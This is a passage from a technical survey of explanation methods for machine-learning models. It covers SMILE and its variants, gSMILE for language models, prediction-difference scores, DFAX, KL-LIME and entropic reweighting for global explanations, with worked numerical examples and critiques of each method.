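Averaging the predictions has a larger effect. Suppose a classifier with one feature returns 1 when $x$ is above 0 and 0 otherwise. At $x=0.1$, LIME would record the classifier's output, which is 1, while SMILE records the average output over a cloud of points. If the cloud is centred at 0.1 and has a standard deviation of 0.2, about 69% of its points lie above 0, so the surrogate's target is 0.69. For a cloud centred at −0.1, the target is 0.31, though the classifier returns 0 at −0.1.

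The surrogate therefore approximates a different function, $\tilde f(x)=\Phi(x/\sigma_2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. This function rises gradually from 0 to 1 around the point where the classifier jumps.

The effect on the coefficient can be worked out exactly for one feature. Suppose that the perturbed inputs, once weighted, follow a Gaussian around $x$ with standard deviation $s$. If the surrogate is fitted to single predictions, as in LIME, a standard result called Stein's lemma gives its slope as the average slope of the classifier over that Gaussian. Averaging over clouds widens the Gaussian:

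$$\beta_{\text{single}}=\mathbb E_{u\sim N(x,\,s^2)}[f'(u)],\qquad \beta_{\text{cloud}}=\mathbb E_{u\sim N(x,\,s^2+\sigma_2^2)}[f'(u)] .$$

The step classifier's slope is all at 0, so each coefficient is the height of the corresponding Gaussian curve at 0. With $x=0.1$, $s=0.3$ and $\sigma_2=0.2$, the coefficient is 1.26 for single predictions and 1.06 for averaged ones. Fitting single predictions in a wider neighbourhood, with a standard deviation of 0.36, also gives 1.06. So in this setting, SMILE with Wasserstein weights gives the same coefficient as LIME with a wider neighbourhood, apart from random error.

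Smoothing can help with models built from decision trees. Their outputs are made of many small steps, and the average trend across the steps is often more informative than the exact position of one of them. But smoothing can also hide a step that the user needs to know about. If a classifier flags every mole wider than 6 mm, the doctor of a patient with a 6.1 mm mole should learn that there is a sharp threshold just below that width. A surrogate fitted to the smoothed function would show a gentle increase with width, so it could match that function almost perfectly and still be misleading about the classifier.

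Aslansefat and colleagues write that the local perturbations make SMILE more robust to manipulation but can make it less precise about individual features, and that changing the number of local perturbations adjusts this trade-off. In the step example, however, a larger $M$ only brings the average closer to 0.69. The amount of smoothing depends on the spread, $\sigma_2$. Reducing $\sigma_2$ from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the value to be fitted from 0.69 to 0.98.

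### Distances that stop growing

Replacing Wasserstein with one of the other ECDF distances changes the weights much more. The table below compares a cloud centred at 0 with clouds centred progressively further away. Every cloud has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the weights use $\sigma=1$.

| Centre of the other cloud | Wasserstein | Weight | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
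| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 5 | about $10^{-11}$ | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the clouds no longer overlap. A cloud centred at 5 therefore gets almost as much weight as one centred at 1. This makes the explanation less local, because the surrogate has to fit the classifier's behaviour far from the input as well as near it. Only the spread of the original draws, $\sigma_1$, then keeps the explanation local.

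A narrower kernel prevents this but also reduces the weight of nearby clouds. With $\sigma=0.3$, clouds that do not overlap the original get a weight of about 0.00001, and the weight of the cloud centred at 0.2 falls from 0.86 to 0.20. Only clouds that overlap heavily with the original keep much weight, so the size of the neighbourhood depends on the spread of the clouds, $\sigma_2$, which the user may have chosen for other reasons.

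Kuiper, Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling have the same problem, because they too depend only on the order of the pooled values, which stops changing once the clouds have separated. Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling also grow with the number of points, so a kernel width that suits clouds of 10 points would give far smaller weights to clouds of 1,000.

### Images and the position of pixels

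LIME's weights for images are crude because they depend only on how many superpixels a mask keeps, not on which ones. If a mask keeps $k$ of $K$ superpixels, its cosine distance from the all-ones mask is $1-\sqrt{k/K}$. *From Machine Learning to Generative AI* predicts that SMILE will be more accurate because it compares whole images rather than masks. How much extra information SMILE gets depends on how it applies an ECDF distance to two images.

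Aslansefat and colleagues refer to an earlier method for monitoring road-sign classifiers, described in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, 2021). It compares a batch of new images with the training images for a class. It splits each 30-by-30-pixel image into red, green and blue, turns each colour into a list of 900 values, and measures the distance between the two groups at each pixel. Each group contains many images, so every pixel position has its own distribution of values. The maps for one speed-limit sign showed larger differences in the middle of the image than at the edges, so the method preserved information about position.

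SMILE compares one original image with one masked image, so each has a single value per position. One option is to compute the Wasserstein distance at each position and average the results. The Wasserstein distance between two single values is their absolute difference, so this average is the mean absolute difference between the images. The other option is to pool all the pixels of each image into one sample, whose ECDF ignores position.

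For Wasserstein distance, both options give the same answer if every masked pixel gets the same fill value $c$. Darker pixels move up to $c$ and lighter ones move down to it, and no rearrangement is cheaper than moving each pixel directly. With $n$ pixels of brightness $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the distance is

$$W=\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}|p_i-c| .$$

Neither SMILE nor LIME then takes account of where a superpixel is. Compared with LIME's distance, SMILE's adds only the size of each superpixel and how much its brightness differs from the fill.

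Suppose a greyscale photograph has ten superpixels of equal size, including a dark lesion with brightness 0.3 and a white ruler with brightness 0.9, and the fill is a grey of 0.5. Greying out the lesion gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.02, and greying out the ruler gives 0.04. LIME's distance is 0.05 in both cases. SMILE would therefore give less weight to the photograph without the ruler than to the one without the lesion, only because the ruler's brightness is further from the fill. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance on pooled pixels is 0.1 for greying out either one, and still only 0.1 for greying out both, because one change raises the ECDF and the other lowers it over a different range of brightness, so the largest gap doesn't grow.

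One clear advantage of comparing images, as Aslansefat and colleagues point out, is that it works with other kinds of perturbation, such as added noise. LIME's mask records only whether a superpixel was altered, so faint noise and a solid grey patch give the same distance, whereas a distance computed between the images can differ for the two.

Kleinlein and colleagues also replaced LIME's image distance, but with MS-SSIM, a measure of perceived similarity that compares the structure of two images at several scales. They were concerned that images with flat patches look nothing like the photographs a classifier learns from, so they perturbed images with noise, blur or altered contrast instead. They tested a transformer-based image classifier on 25 reference images with distorted copies, and measured how much the explanation changed between an image and its distorted copy. They concluded that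 the perceptual distance partly made up for not having the classifier's training data.

They also ran a simpler experiment with two features, where they could sample from the true distribution of the data. As the perturbed inputs came closer to that distribution, the surrogate's coefficients came closer to those of a surrogate trained on real data from the same neighbourhood. This result also matters for SMILE, because its distance only reweights the perturbed images it has already drawn, and no set of weights can compensate if none of those images looks like a real photograph.

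*ConceptSMILE* departs further from LIME by using a different surrogate. Mollapour and colleagues alter regions of retinal photographs and measure how a model's confidence in concepts such as "blood vessels" or "optic disc" changes. They weight the altered images by cosine or Wasserstein distance, then fit XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. XGBoost can represent interactions, like the one between the lesion and the ruler, that a sum of separate contributions cannot. But it is harder to interpret because it has no single coefficient for each region.

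### What it costs

Aslansefat and colleagues report that explaining one photograph of a dog took about a minute with LIME and four to five minutes with SMILE. They attribute the difference to the distance each method uses. They say that computing a cosine distance takes $O(n)$ time and computing a Wasserstein distance takes $O(n^3\log n)$, where $n$ is the number of values to compare. To reduce the computing time, they suggest using graphics processors or Sinkhorn's method, a fast approximation.

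The second figure applies to the general transport problem, with arbitrary costs between outcomes. For single numbers such as brightness values, sorting both samples is enough, which takes $O(n\log n)$ steps. For an image with 90,000 pixels, $n\log_2 n$ is about 1.5 million, while $n^3\log_2 n$ is about $10^{16}$. At ten billion steps a second, the general method would need about two weeks for a single masked image, so a method that produces an explanation in five minutes cannot be solving the general problem at that size.

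For tabular data, querying the model may take more computation than calculating the distances. LIME queries the model once per perturbed input, while SMILE queries it $M$ times. With 1,000 perturbed inputs and $M = 10$, LIME makes 1,000 queries and SMILE makes 10,000. A fair comparison would give LIME the same number of queries as SMILE, since more samples would make LIME's results more consistent too.

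### Point clouds: a test of the distance alone

A point cloud is a set of points in three dimensions that records the shape of an object, often from a laser scanner. *Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE* (Ahmadi, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024) applies SMILE to PointNet, a neural network that classifies such objects. The method groups the points into clusters, which serve the same role as superpixels in an image. Random masks keep or remove each cluster with equal probability, and the network classifies the remaining points. The method then computes an ECDF distance along each of the three coordinates, converts their sum to a weight and fits a linear surrogate.

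Here SMILE uses no Gaussian clouds and does not average predictions, so comparing it with LIME isolates the effect of the distance. The effect was very small. When Ahmadi and colleagues highlighted the top 20% of clusters on an aeroplane of 1,024 points, LIME and SMILE produced identical maps, which marked the tail and wings as most important. With 32 clusters, $R^2$, a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was 0.529 for LIME and between 0.536 and 0.539 for three versions of SMILE. When they inserted a small ball of points at various places on the aeroplane, the explanations of both methods changed by the same amount on average. Both methods failed when every point was its own cluster, which is unsurprising because the surrogate then had to estimate 1,024 coefficients from 1,000 masked objects.

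Ahmadi and colleagues single out the Anderson–Darling version for its much lower losses, but their figures suggest that it gave every masked object the same weight, $10^{-8}$. With both 64 and 128 clusters, its weighted squared error is $10^{-8}$ times its unweighted squared error, to every digit reported. Their formula does not divide by the total weight, so weights this small would make the weighted error tiny even if the fit were poor. The fit would also become an ordinary unweighted regression, in which the average error is zero by construction. Equal weights would explain why this version's results hardly varied with the kernel width, and would mean that the version with the best $R^2$ did not use the distance.

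The running times were also close: 16.75 seconds for LIME, 17.08 for SMILE with Wasserstein and 18.77 with Kolmogorov–Smirnov.

The explanations could still be useful. PointNet correctly classified only 11 of the 18 people in the test set. Most people in the dataset hold an object such as a sword or gun, and SMILE's maps marked these objects as important when the network classified the person correctly. The network struggled with people who stood normally and held nothing. Like the rulers beside moles, the weapons seem to have become part of what the network learned to recognise. But LIME's maps matched SMILE's on the aeroplane, so there is little reason to credit the statistical distance for this finding.

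### Geo-SMILE

*Geo-SMILE* explains regressors, which are models that predict a number instead of a class. Its three examples use XGBoost to predict next month's crime count in areas of Hull, house prices in Seattle and demand for ride-hailing in Chicago. The method aims to separate how the model responds to the features of a place, such as the age of its houses, from how it responds to the location itself, and fits one surrogate for each.

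In the feature branch, a mask keeps each feature with probability one half and otherwise replaces it with its median. The same mask applies to every row of the dataset, and the coordinates don't change. In the geographical branch, the features stay the same and some areas move. Each moved area receives the coordinates of the centre of another, randomly chosen area. In Hull, each perturbation moves between 5 and 10 of the city's 168 areas.

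Both branches repeat each perturbation 10 times with a little Gaussian noise and average the model's predictions, so the surrogate fits a smoothed version of the model, as in SMILE. In the feature branch, the noise also gives yes-or-no features values that no real house could have, such as 0.03. Switching it off for four yes-or-no or similarly graded features in Seattle did not materially change the coefficients. With 4,000 masks, each branch requires predictions for 40,000 altered copies of the dataset.

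To compute the weights, *Geo-SMILE* divides each column by its standard deviation, measures the Wasserstein distance between the original and altered values of that column, and adds up the distances:

$$D_j=\sum_{c} W(\hat F_{0,c},\hat F_{j,c}),\qquad w_j=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{D_j}{\sigma}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\hat F_{0,c}$ is the ECDF of column $c$ in the original data and $\hat F_{j,c}$ is its ECDF after perturbation $j$. The width $\sigma$ is the median distance over the perturbations used for training, so a perturbation at the median distance has a weight of $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. The surrogate is a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients.

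In the feature branch, masking a column replaces all its values with a constant, so the formula for masked pixels applies again. Ignoring the added noise, the distance for a masked column is its average deviation from the median, measured in standard deviations, which is about 0.8 for any column with a bell-shaped distribution. If all the columns have that shape, the weight depends almost entirely on how many columns the mask removes, much as it does in LIME. But for a yes-or-no feature that is true of 1% of houses, as a waterfront location might be, the distance is only 0.1. Masking that column hardly reduces the weight, even if it greatly changes the predicted price of a few houses.

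The weights are also the same for every row. To explain the price of one house, *Geo-SMILE* replaces the average prediction with the predictions for that house but keeps the weights calculated from the whole dataset. A typical house, with every feature near the median, barely changes under any mask, while a mansion changes a lot. Each mask still gets the same weight for both houses, so the explanation is local only in that the surrogate fits one house's predictions. The weights do not measure how far the perturbed inputs are from that house.

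In the geographical branch, summing the distances for separate columns can miss a move completely. If two areas of Hull with the same number of records swap places, the lists of eastings and northings contain the same values as before. The distance is then zero apart from the noise, so the perturbation gets nearly full weight however far apart the areas are. *Geo-SMILE* notes that the sum is not a true distance in two-dimensional space. One could avoid the problem without a statistical distance by averaging how far each area moved.

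The coefficients in this branch, with their signs reversed, are called GeoSensitivity. A positive value means that keeping an area where it is gives a higher average prediction than moving it to a random location. The average covers the whole dataset, so an area with more records can have a larger coefficient simply because moving it changes more rows. A moved area also keeps its own features, so the model may have to predict house prices for combinations of buildings and locations that do not exist in the data. *Geo-SMILE* therefore limits its claims to how the model responds under the chosen relocation scheme, and does not treat the coefficients as causal effects of location.

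## Local explanations that measure how far the output moves

SMILE uses a statistical distance to decide how much each perturbed input counts in a fit. A more direct approach makes the distance itself the explanation. The investigator removes a feature, compares the classifier's output distributions with and without it, and takes the distance between them, the output shift, as the feature's score:

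$$s_i = D\bigl(f(x),\, f(x_{\setminus i})\bigr) .$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$, and $D$ can be any of the distances between outputs described earlier. The calculation needs no surrogate. If removing a feature means replacing it with one fixed value, the calculation takes one extra query per feature.

### Prediction differences

In 2008, before LIME, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed scoring a feature by how much the probability of a class changes when the feature's value is unknown. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) explains that a positive difference means the feature was evidence for the class, and a negative difference means it was evidence against the class.

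Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, describe measuring the difference by subtracting either the probabilities or their base-2 logarithms, which gives an answer in bits. The choice changes the relative scores of an image's parts even with one class. In the two-part photograph, subtracting probabilities gives the ruler 0.8 and the lesion 0.4, so the ruler scores twice as high. With logarithms, the scores are 3.17 and 0.85 bits, and the ruler's is almost four times the lesion's.

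Most classifiers cannot accept an input with a value missing. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), which builds on the 2008 method, lists three ways around this. A few classifiers allow a feature to be marked as unknown. Retraining the classifier without the feature is another option, but it is impractical for large networks, and it also produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. The third option is to average the predictions over the values that the feature could have taken:

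$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus i})=\sum_{v} p(x_i=v\mid x_{\setminus i})\;p(c\mid x_{\setminus i},\,x_i=v) .$$

Each possible value $v$ is weighted by its probability given the other features. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko simplified this by using each value's frequency in the whole dataset, which treats the features as independent.

### gSMILE, step by step

A signed difference works when the output of interest is a single probability. A language model outputs text, which can't be subtracted, so gSMILE uses a distance instead. For a prompt such as "What is the meaning of life?", Dehghani and colleagues proceed as follows.

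1. Create perturbed prompts by dropping or replacing some of the words. A mask $z_j$ records which words prompt $j$ keeps.
2. Send the original prompt and every perturbed prompt to the model, and record the response to each.
3. Measure the output shift $\Delta_j$ between the original response and response $j$. The measure is Word Mover's Distance, a Wasserstein distance between the words of two texts, in which the cost of turning one word into another is the distance between their embeddings.
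4. Test whether each shift is larger than chance would produce, and drop the perturbed prompts that fail the test.
5. Measure the Word Mover's Distance $\delta_j$ between the original prompt and prompt $j$, and convert it to a locality weight $w_j$ with LIME's formula.
6. Fit a linear surrogate to the shifts by minimising $\sum_j w_j\,(\Delta_j-\theta_0-\theta^{\top}z_j)^2$, and display the coefficients $\theta$ as a heat map over the prompt.

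The surrogate predicts how far the response moves from the original, rather than its content. Keeping an important word keeps the response close to the original, so important words have negative coefficients when 1 means a word was kept.

Dehghani also applies the method to models that edit images from written instructions. The masks still remove words from an instruction, such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing", but the method measures the output shift between the edited images. Computing the distances adds little to the running time. With 60 perturbed prompts on GPT-3.5, gSMILE took 171 seconds and LIME took 157.

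The test in step 4 pools the word embeddings from the two responses, draws two random sets of the original sizes from the pool, and measures the distance between them. After 100,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of random distances that exceed the observed one. Dehghani and colleagues use the test to keep chance differences out of the regression, but dropping small shifts also discards evidence that a word does not matter. Suppose a prompt has two words, and the response changes completely whenever the first is missing and never otherwise. The masks that keep the first word give a shift of 0, so the test removes them. The remaining masks all lack the first word, so the regression has nothing to compare them with and cannot estimate that word's effect.

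### Estimating an output distribution from text

A classifier that reports probabilities returns its whole output distribution in a single query. A language model also has an output distribution, over all the texts it might write, but each query usually returns only one text sampled from it. gSMILE defines the output shift as a distance between two such distributions, but its procedure compares one text from each.

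The difference can be large. If a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, whatever the prompt, the true output shift is zero for every mask, but about half the responses will differ from the original one. The resampling test does not solve this, because it compares the words within two responses, not repeated responses to the same prompt.

An unusual original response can reverse the result. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 when the prompt contains a certain word and 0.5 when it does not. If the original response is "no", 90% of responses to prompts with the word will differ from it, but only 50% of responses to prompts without the word will. Removing the word therefore appears to bring the output closer to the original. Using more masks will not correct this, because every comparison uses the same original response.

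The remedy is to sample several responses to each prompt. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) measures how similar the responses to the original prompt are to one another, which shows how much they vary by chance. It then measures how similar they are to the responses to the altered prompt, and compares the two sets of similarities. A permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the data between the two groups, gives a p-value. A later version, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), shuffles the responses rather than the similarity scores, because the scores are correlated with one another and shuffling them is not valid. It also warns that a high p-value means only that the chosen similarity measure found no shift in meaning, and the distributions of texts may still differ.

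For questions with short answers, it is simpler to count how often the answer changes. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) does this after removing one part of a prompt at a time, and calls the fraction of changed answers the flip rate. One prompt asks how many hours two people need for a 360-piece puzzle. The model answered 1, correctly, in all five samples. With the size of the puzzle and the speed of the two people removed, it still answered 1 in four samples out of five, a flip rate of 0.2. Five samples give only a rough estimate, since a part whose removal changes the answer 5% of the time would still produce at least one flip in 23% of such experiments.

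### Jensen–Shannon divergence for parts of a prompt

Sampling is unnecessary when a language model's next-token probabilities are available. The model resembles a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. Li and colleagues delete one sentence at a time from the source text and keep the response fixed. At each token of the response, they compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities with and without the sentence. They rank the sentences by the sum of these divergences, without using a surrogate model.

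Liu and colleagues use the same divergence in IHDec to measure the influence of everything that came from one source:

$$I(R)=\mathrm{JS}\bigl(P(\cdot\mid \text{whole prompt}),\;P(\cdot\mid \text{prompt without } R)\bigr) .$$

$R$ might be the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, or the user's messages. The operator's instructions are supposed to take priority in a conflict, so Liu and colleagues count it as a violation when the user's messages have more influence than the system prompt. They measured influence at the first token of the reply in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow this priority. In single exchanges, the system prompt mostly had more influence than the user's messages when the model followed the right instruction. In longer conversations, the system prompt's average influence no longer exceeded that of the user's messages, even when the model followed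 the right instruction.

How much a message influences a reply is therefore different from whether the reply obeys it. A user's message usually contains the task, so removing it would change almost any reply, including one that follows the operator's rules perfectly. The measure can still be useful for control. IHDec adjusts the next-token probabilities when it detects a violation, and in longer conversations with conflicting instructions it raised the ordinary Llama model's rule-following score from 31.2% to 50.7%.

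### A distance has no direction

A distance is never negative, so it cannot show whether a feature supported the prediction or opposed it. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" with probability 0.6. Removing word A lowers the probability to 0.4, and removing word B raises it to 0.8. A was evidence for "yes" and B was evidence against it, but the total variation distance is 0.2 in both cases. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.020 for A and 0.024 for B, so B scores higher even though removing A changes the answer to "no" and removing B leaves it at "yes".

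Fitting a surrogate to the distances can worsen the problem. If the two effects are additive, removing both words returns the probability to 0.6. The table compares this classifier with one that outputs "yes" whenever A or B is present.

| Words kept | Opposing words: P(yes) | Shift | A or B: P(yes) | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| A only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
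| neither | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When all four masks have equal weight, a word's coefficient is the average shift with the word kept minus the average shift with it removed. For the opposing words, both averages are 0.1, so both coefficients are zero. A heat map would make both words look irrelevant. Fitting the surrogate to P(yes) instead gives 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, and reproduces all four outputs exactly. For a classifier, it is better to report the signed change in each class's probability and use the distance to summarize the overall size of these changes.

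The loss of direction also limits what gSMILE can show about bias. Dehghani and colleagues asked models for the meaning of life "from men's perspective" and "from women's perspective", and found that GPT-3.5 tended to give more weight to "women" than to "men", which suggests that "women" moved the response further. The score does not show whether the response became more or less stereotyped, or only mentioned different topics.

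With next-token probabilities, an investigator can recover some of this information by checking which tokens contributed to the divergence. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a prompt that reveals the user's identity with a neutral one. In the high-divergence cases inspected, 20 tokens from vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 accounted for over 90% of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. These tokens were mostly the beginnings of words associated with the identity, so they gave some idea of what had changed.

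### When either feature is enough

In the right half of the table, removing A alone or B alone gives a shift of 0, although the answer depends only on A and B. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses this example, in the form "1 OR 1", to criticise methods that remove one feature at a time, because these methods rate both values as irrelevant.

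Real classifiers do this too. When Gu and Tresp removed the head or part of the body from a photograph of two zebras, the probability of "zebra" never changed by more than 0.01 in any of the five well-known image networks they tested. The same problem could affect Li and colleagues' method if two sentences in a source text state the same fact, because deleting either one leaves the other to support the answer.

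Regression over all four masks handles this case better. With equal weights, the average shift is 0 when A is present and 0.5 when it is absent, so A has a coefficient of −0.5, and B has the same. Only the mask that removes both words shifts the output, and locality weights reduce its influence. If each removal multiplies the weight by $w$, each coefficient becomes $-w/(1+w)$, which is −0.33 when the weight halves with each removal and −0.09 when it falls to a tenth. A very local surrogate therefore gives both words coefficients near zero, close to the zero effect found by removing one word at a time.

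Gu and Tresp propose instead keeping one feature, removing all the others, and measuring how much of the prediction remains. For a classifier that returns the maximum of three values, with the input $(1,1,0)$, their method gives scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, whereas removing one feature at a time gives three zeros. But their method can't identify the relevant features if the classifier requires the first two together. Keeping any single feature then preserves none of the prediction, so the same formula gives all three equal scores, including the irrelevant third one.

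Removing single features works for the opposing words but fails for "A or B", and regressing the distance on all masks with equal weights does the reverse, so neither method is sufficient in general.

### How the reference value changes the score

Every score so far depends on what replaces a removed feature, even when the classifier and input stay the same. For "1 OR 1", replacing removed values with 0 makes the output 0 when both are missing. The Shapley values split the rise from 0 to 1 equally, so each feature scores 1/2. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead average over 0 and 1, treating them as equally likely. Two random values give 1 three times out of four, so the average output rises only from 3/4 to 1, and each feature scores 1/8.

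Suppose, similarly, that a classifier returns 1 for moles wider than 6 mm and 0 for others, and that a patient's mole is 7 mm wide. Three reasonable reference values give very different output shifts:

| Replacement for the width | Average output | Output shift |
|---|---|---|
| The median, 4 mm | 0 | 1 |
| A random mole from the clinic, of which 30% exceed 6 mm | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A random mole with a similar area, of which 90% exceed 6 mm | 0.9 | 0.1 |

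In the last row, the replacement is consistent with the patient's other measurements, as the averaging formula above requires. But the area already provides most of the information that the width would. The width scores low because it adds little information to the rest of the record, even though it is the only measurement the classifier uses.

When replacements are random, it also matters whether the outputs are averaged before or after measuring distance. If the original output is 0.6 and half the replacements give 0.4 and half give 0.8, the average output is 0.6 and its distance from the original is 0. Measuring each output's distance and then averaging gives 0.2. For total variation and other convex distances, the average distance is never smaller than the distance to the average output.

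Gu and Tresp warn that covering part of an image with a fixed value may add features that the classifier responds to. Removing a word from a language model's prompt can cause a similar problem. Without "meaning", the example prompt becomes "What is the of life?", and Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge that degraded prompts can produce irrelevant or false responses. Part of the output shift may therefore come from the broken sentence rather than the missing word.

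### DFAX: staying within the data

One response to these difficulties is to stop creating artificial inputs. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, define feature attribution so that an explanation is valid only if the distribution of real data supports it. They rule out any method that builds its explanation from altered records, including LIME, which perturbs inputs at random, and the usual implementations of SHAP, which combine values from different records.

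Their own method, DFAX, starts with a dataset and the classifier's prediction for each record. It divides the records into those with the same predicted class as the input, $y^*$, and all the others. For each feature, it then compares how typical the input's value is of the two groups:

$$I_i=\hat p_i(x_i\mid y^*)-\hat p_i(x_i\mid \text{other classes}) .$$

Each $\hat p_i$ is a kernel density estimate, which averages the similarity between $x_i$ and the corresponding value in every record of the group, so it is high when many records have a similar value. The score is negative when $x_i$ is more typical of the other classes. Once DFAX has a prediction for each record and for the input, it makes no further queries.

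It also gives a sensible answer for "A or B". If all four combinations of A and B are equally common, A is present in two thirds of the "yes" records and in none of the "no" records. With a kernel narrow enough to count only exact matches, A and B both score 2/3.

But DFAX measures an association between feature values and predictions, which may differ from what the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier uses only the width of a mole, and doctors usually place a ruler beside wide ones. Rulers will be more common in the photographs it classifies as malignant, so DFAX will give the ruler a positive score, although removing it would not change the prediction. DFAX can also miss features that the classifier does use. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when exactly one of A and B is present, and all four combinations of A and B are equally common. Each feature then occurs in half of the "yes" records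 and half of the "no" records, so both score zero. Li and Ting mention that DFAX can use true labels in place of predictions, which would explain the structure of the data without involving a classifier.

Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten datasets of tables, text and images. They replaced the highest-scoring features with random values and recorded how far the predicted probability fell, and they also tested restoring features in the same order. DFAX came first or second on nine of the ten datasets. In another test, on 527 breast-tissue samples, they kept the half of the genes with the highest scores and randomised the rest. The predictions stayed the same for 95.6% of samples when DFAX scored the genes, and for 79.5% when the scores came from DLIME, a version of LIME that uses real neighbouring records. These are strong results, but the tests query the classifier on artificial records, which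 Li and Ting exclude from explanations. They reply that their rule applies to building an explanation, not to evaluating it.

Li and Ting accept that LIME and SHAP have a different aim, which is to understand the model over all possible inputs, but they think this aim has limited practical use. The scale-bar experiment by Winkler and colleagues is a counterexample, because it relied on altered photographs to show cause and effect. In a clinic's unaltered archive, the effect of the bars would be mixed up with that of whatever else distinguishes the photographs that have them.

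### Distances as the fitting loss

A distance can also help to fit a surrogate without becoming the quantity that the surrogate predicts. In Peltola's KL-LIME, the surrogate predicts class probabilities, and KL divergence measures its errors. For a perturbed input $z$ with mask $z'$, the divergence splits into two sums over the classes:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(z),g(z')\bigr)=\sum_c f_c(z)\ln f_c(z)-\sum_c f_c(z)\ln g_c(z') .$$

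The first sum does not depend on the surrogate $g$, so fitting $g$ means maximising the second. With two classes and a logistic surrogate, this is ordinary logistic regression with the classifier's probabilities in place of yes-or-no labels. If the predictions are normal distributions with the same fixed variance $v$, the divergence is $(\mu_f-\mu_g)^2/(2v)$, where $\mu_f$ and $\mu_g$ are their means. Minimising it is then the same as minimising LIME's squared error.

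Because the surrogate predicts probabilities, the signs of its coefficients show which class each feature favours. In the handwritten 8 that the network took for a 3, the left side of the upper loop counted towards 8 and the right side of the digit towards 3. Peltola's network was also Bayesian, meaning it represented uncertainty about its parameters by predicting with many random versions of itself. Fitting a surrogate to each version gave a range of explanations, which varied most on the left side of the upper loop.

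Dunipace and Trippa (2020), in *Interpretable Model Summaries Using the Wasserstein Distance*, fit surrogates to the same kind of uncertain model. They take $T$ predictions for each input, one per sampled set of parameters, and look for $T$ linear surrogates whose predictions are as close as possible to the model's in Wasserstein distance. Unlike KL, this distance stays finite when the two sets of predictions have no values in common.

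With a single prediction per input, however, Dunipace and Trippa's loss reduces to an ordinary regression loss (squared error, for the most common version of the Wasserstein distance). Replacing LIME's squared error with this loss would therefore change nothing for a classifier that returns one fixed set of probabilities. With several predictions per input, they show that the optimal transport plan pairs each surrogate with the set of parameters it was fitted to. The plan then drops out of the formula, leaving $T$ separate regressions linked only by a shared complexity penalty. They write that there is "nothing special about the Wasserstein distance for interpretability per se".

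## Global explanations that shift the input data

The methods so far explain one prediction at a time. A bank that screens loan applications with a classifier may also want to know how the classifier's decisions would change if its applicants were older on average. This requires a global explanation, in which the perturbation is an altered dataset and the response is the share of records that the classifier approves.

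The question is incomplete because an average can be raised in many ways. One could leave out the youngest applicants, count the oldest twice, or add a little to everyone's age, and the classifier might respond differently each time. The two main methods choose the dataset with the required average that is closest to the original. One measures closeness with KL divergence and the other with Wasserstein distance, so they arrive at different datasets.

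### Reweighting the records

Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability*, use KL. Suppose there are $n$ records, and the feature of interest has the values $a_1,\dots,a_n$. In the original dataset every record has weight $1/n$. The altered dataset gives record $i$ a weight $w_i$, and the method finds the weights that minimise

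$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\ln(n\,w_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i w_i=1,\quad \sum_i w_i a_i=t .$$

The first sum is the KL divergence from the altered dataset to the original, and $t$ is the required mean. Because KL rules out new records, only the weights can change. Lagrange multipliers, the standard technique for minimising under constraints, give $\ln(n\,w_i)=\xi a_i+\text{constant}$, and therefore

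$$w_i=\frac{e^{\xi a_i}}{\sum_j e^{\xi a_j}} .$$

The weights rise exponentially with the feature if $\xi$ is positive and fall exponentially if $\xi$ is negative. Exactly one $\xi$ produces the required mean, provided that $t$ lies strictly between the feature's smallest and largest values in the data.

Suppose five applicants are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 years old, and the classifier approves everyone aged 50 or over. It approves two of the five, a share of 0.40. To raise the average age from 40 to 45, $\xi$ must be about 0.0257, so each extra decade multiplies a person's weight by 1.29. The weights become 0.112, 0.145, 0.187, 0.242 and 0.313. The approved share is now the combined weight of the two approved applicants, 0.56.

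Moving a weight of 0.125 from the youngest applicant to the oldest would also give an average age of 45, but with an approved share of 0.525. The KL divergence would be 0.084, compared with 0.063 for the exponential weights. The reported effect of age therefore depends on the choice of distance as well as on the classifier.

Reweighting needs no new queries, because every record keeps the prediction it already had. The method only has to find $\xi$ and recompute a weighted average. Bachoc and colleagues report a running time of 86 seconds on a laptop for a million records and 10 features, with 21 target means per feature. The records also keep their true labels, so the same weights can be used to compute how the classifier's error rate would change. The method can also fix several means together, change a feature's variance, or change the covariance of two features, which measures how much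 they rise and fall together.

### Moving the records

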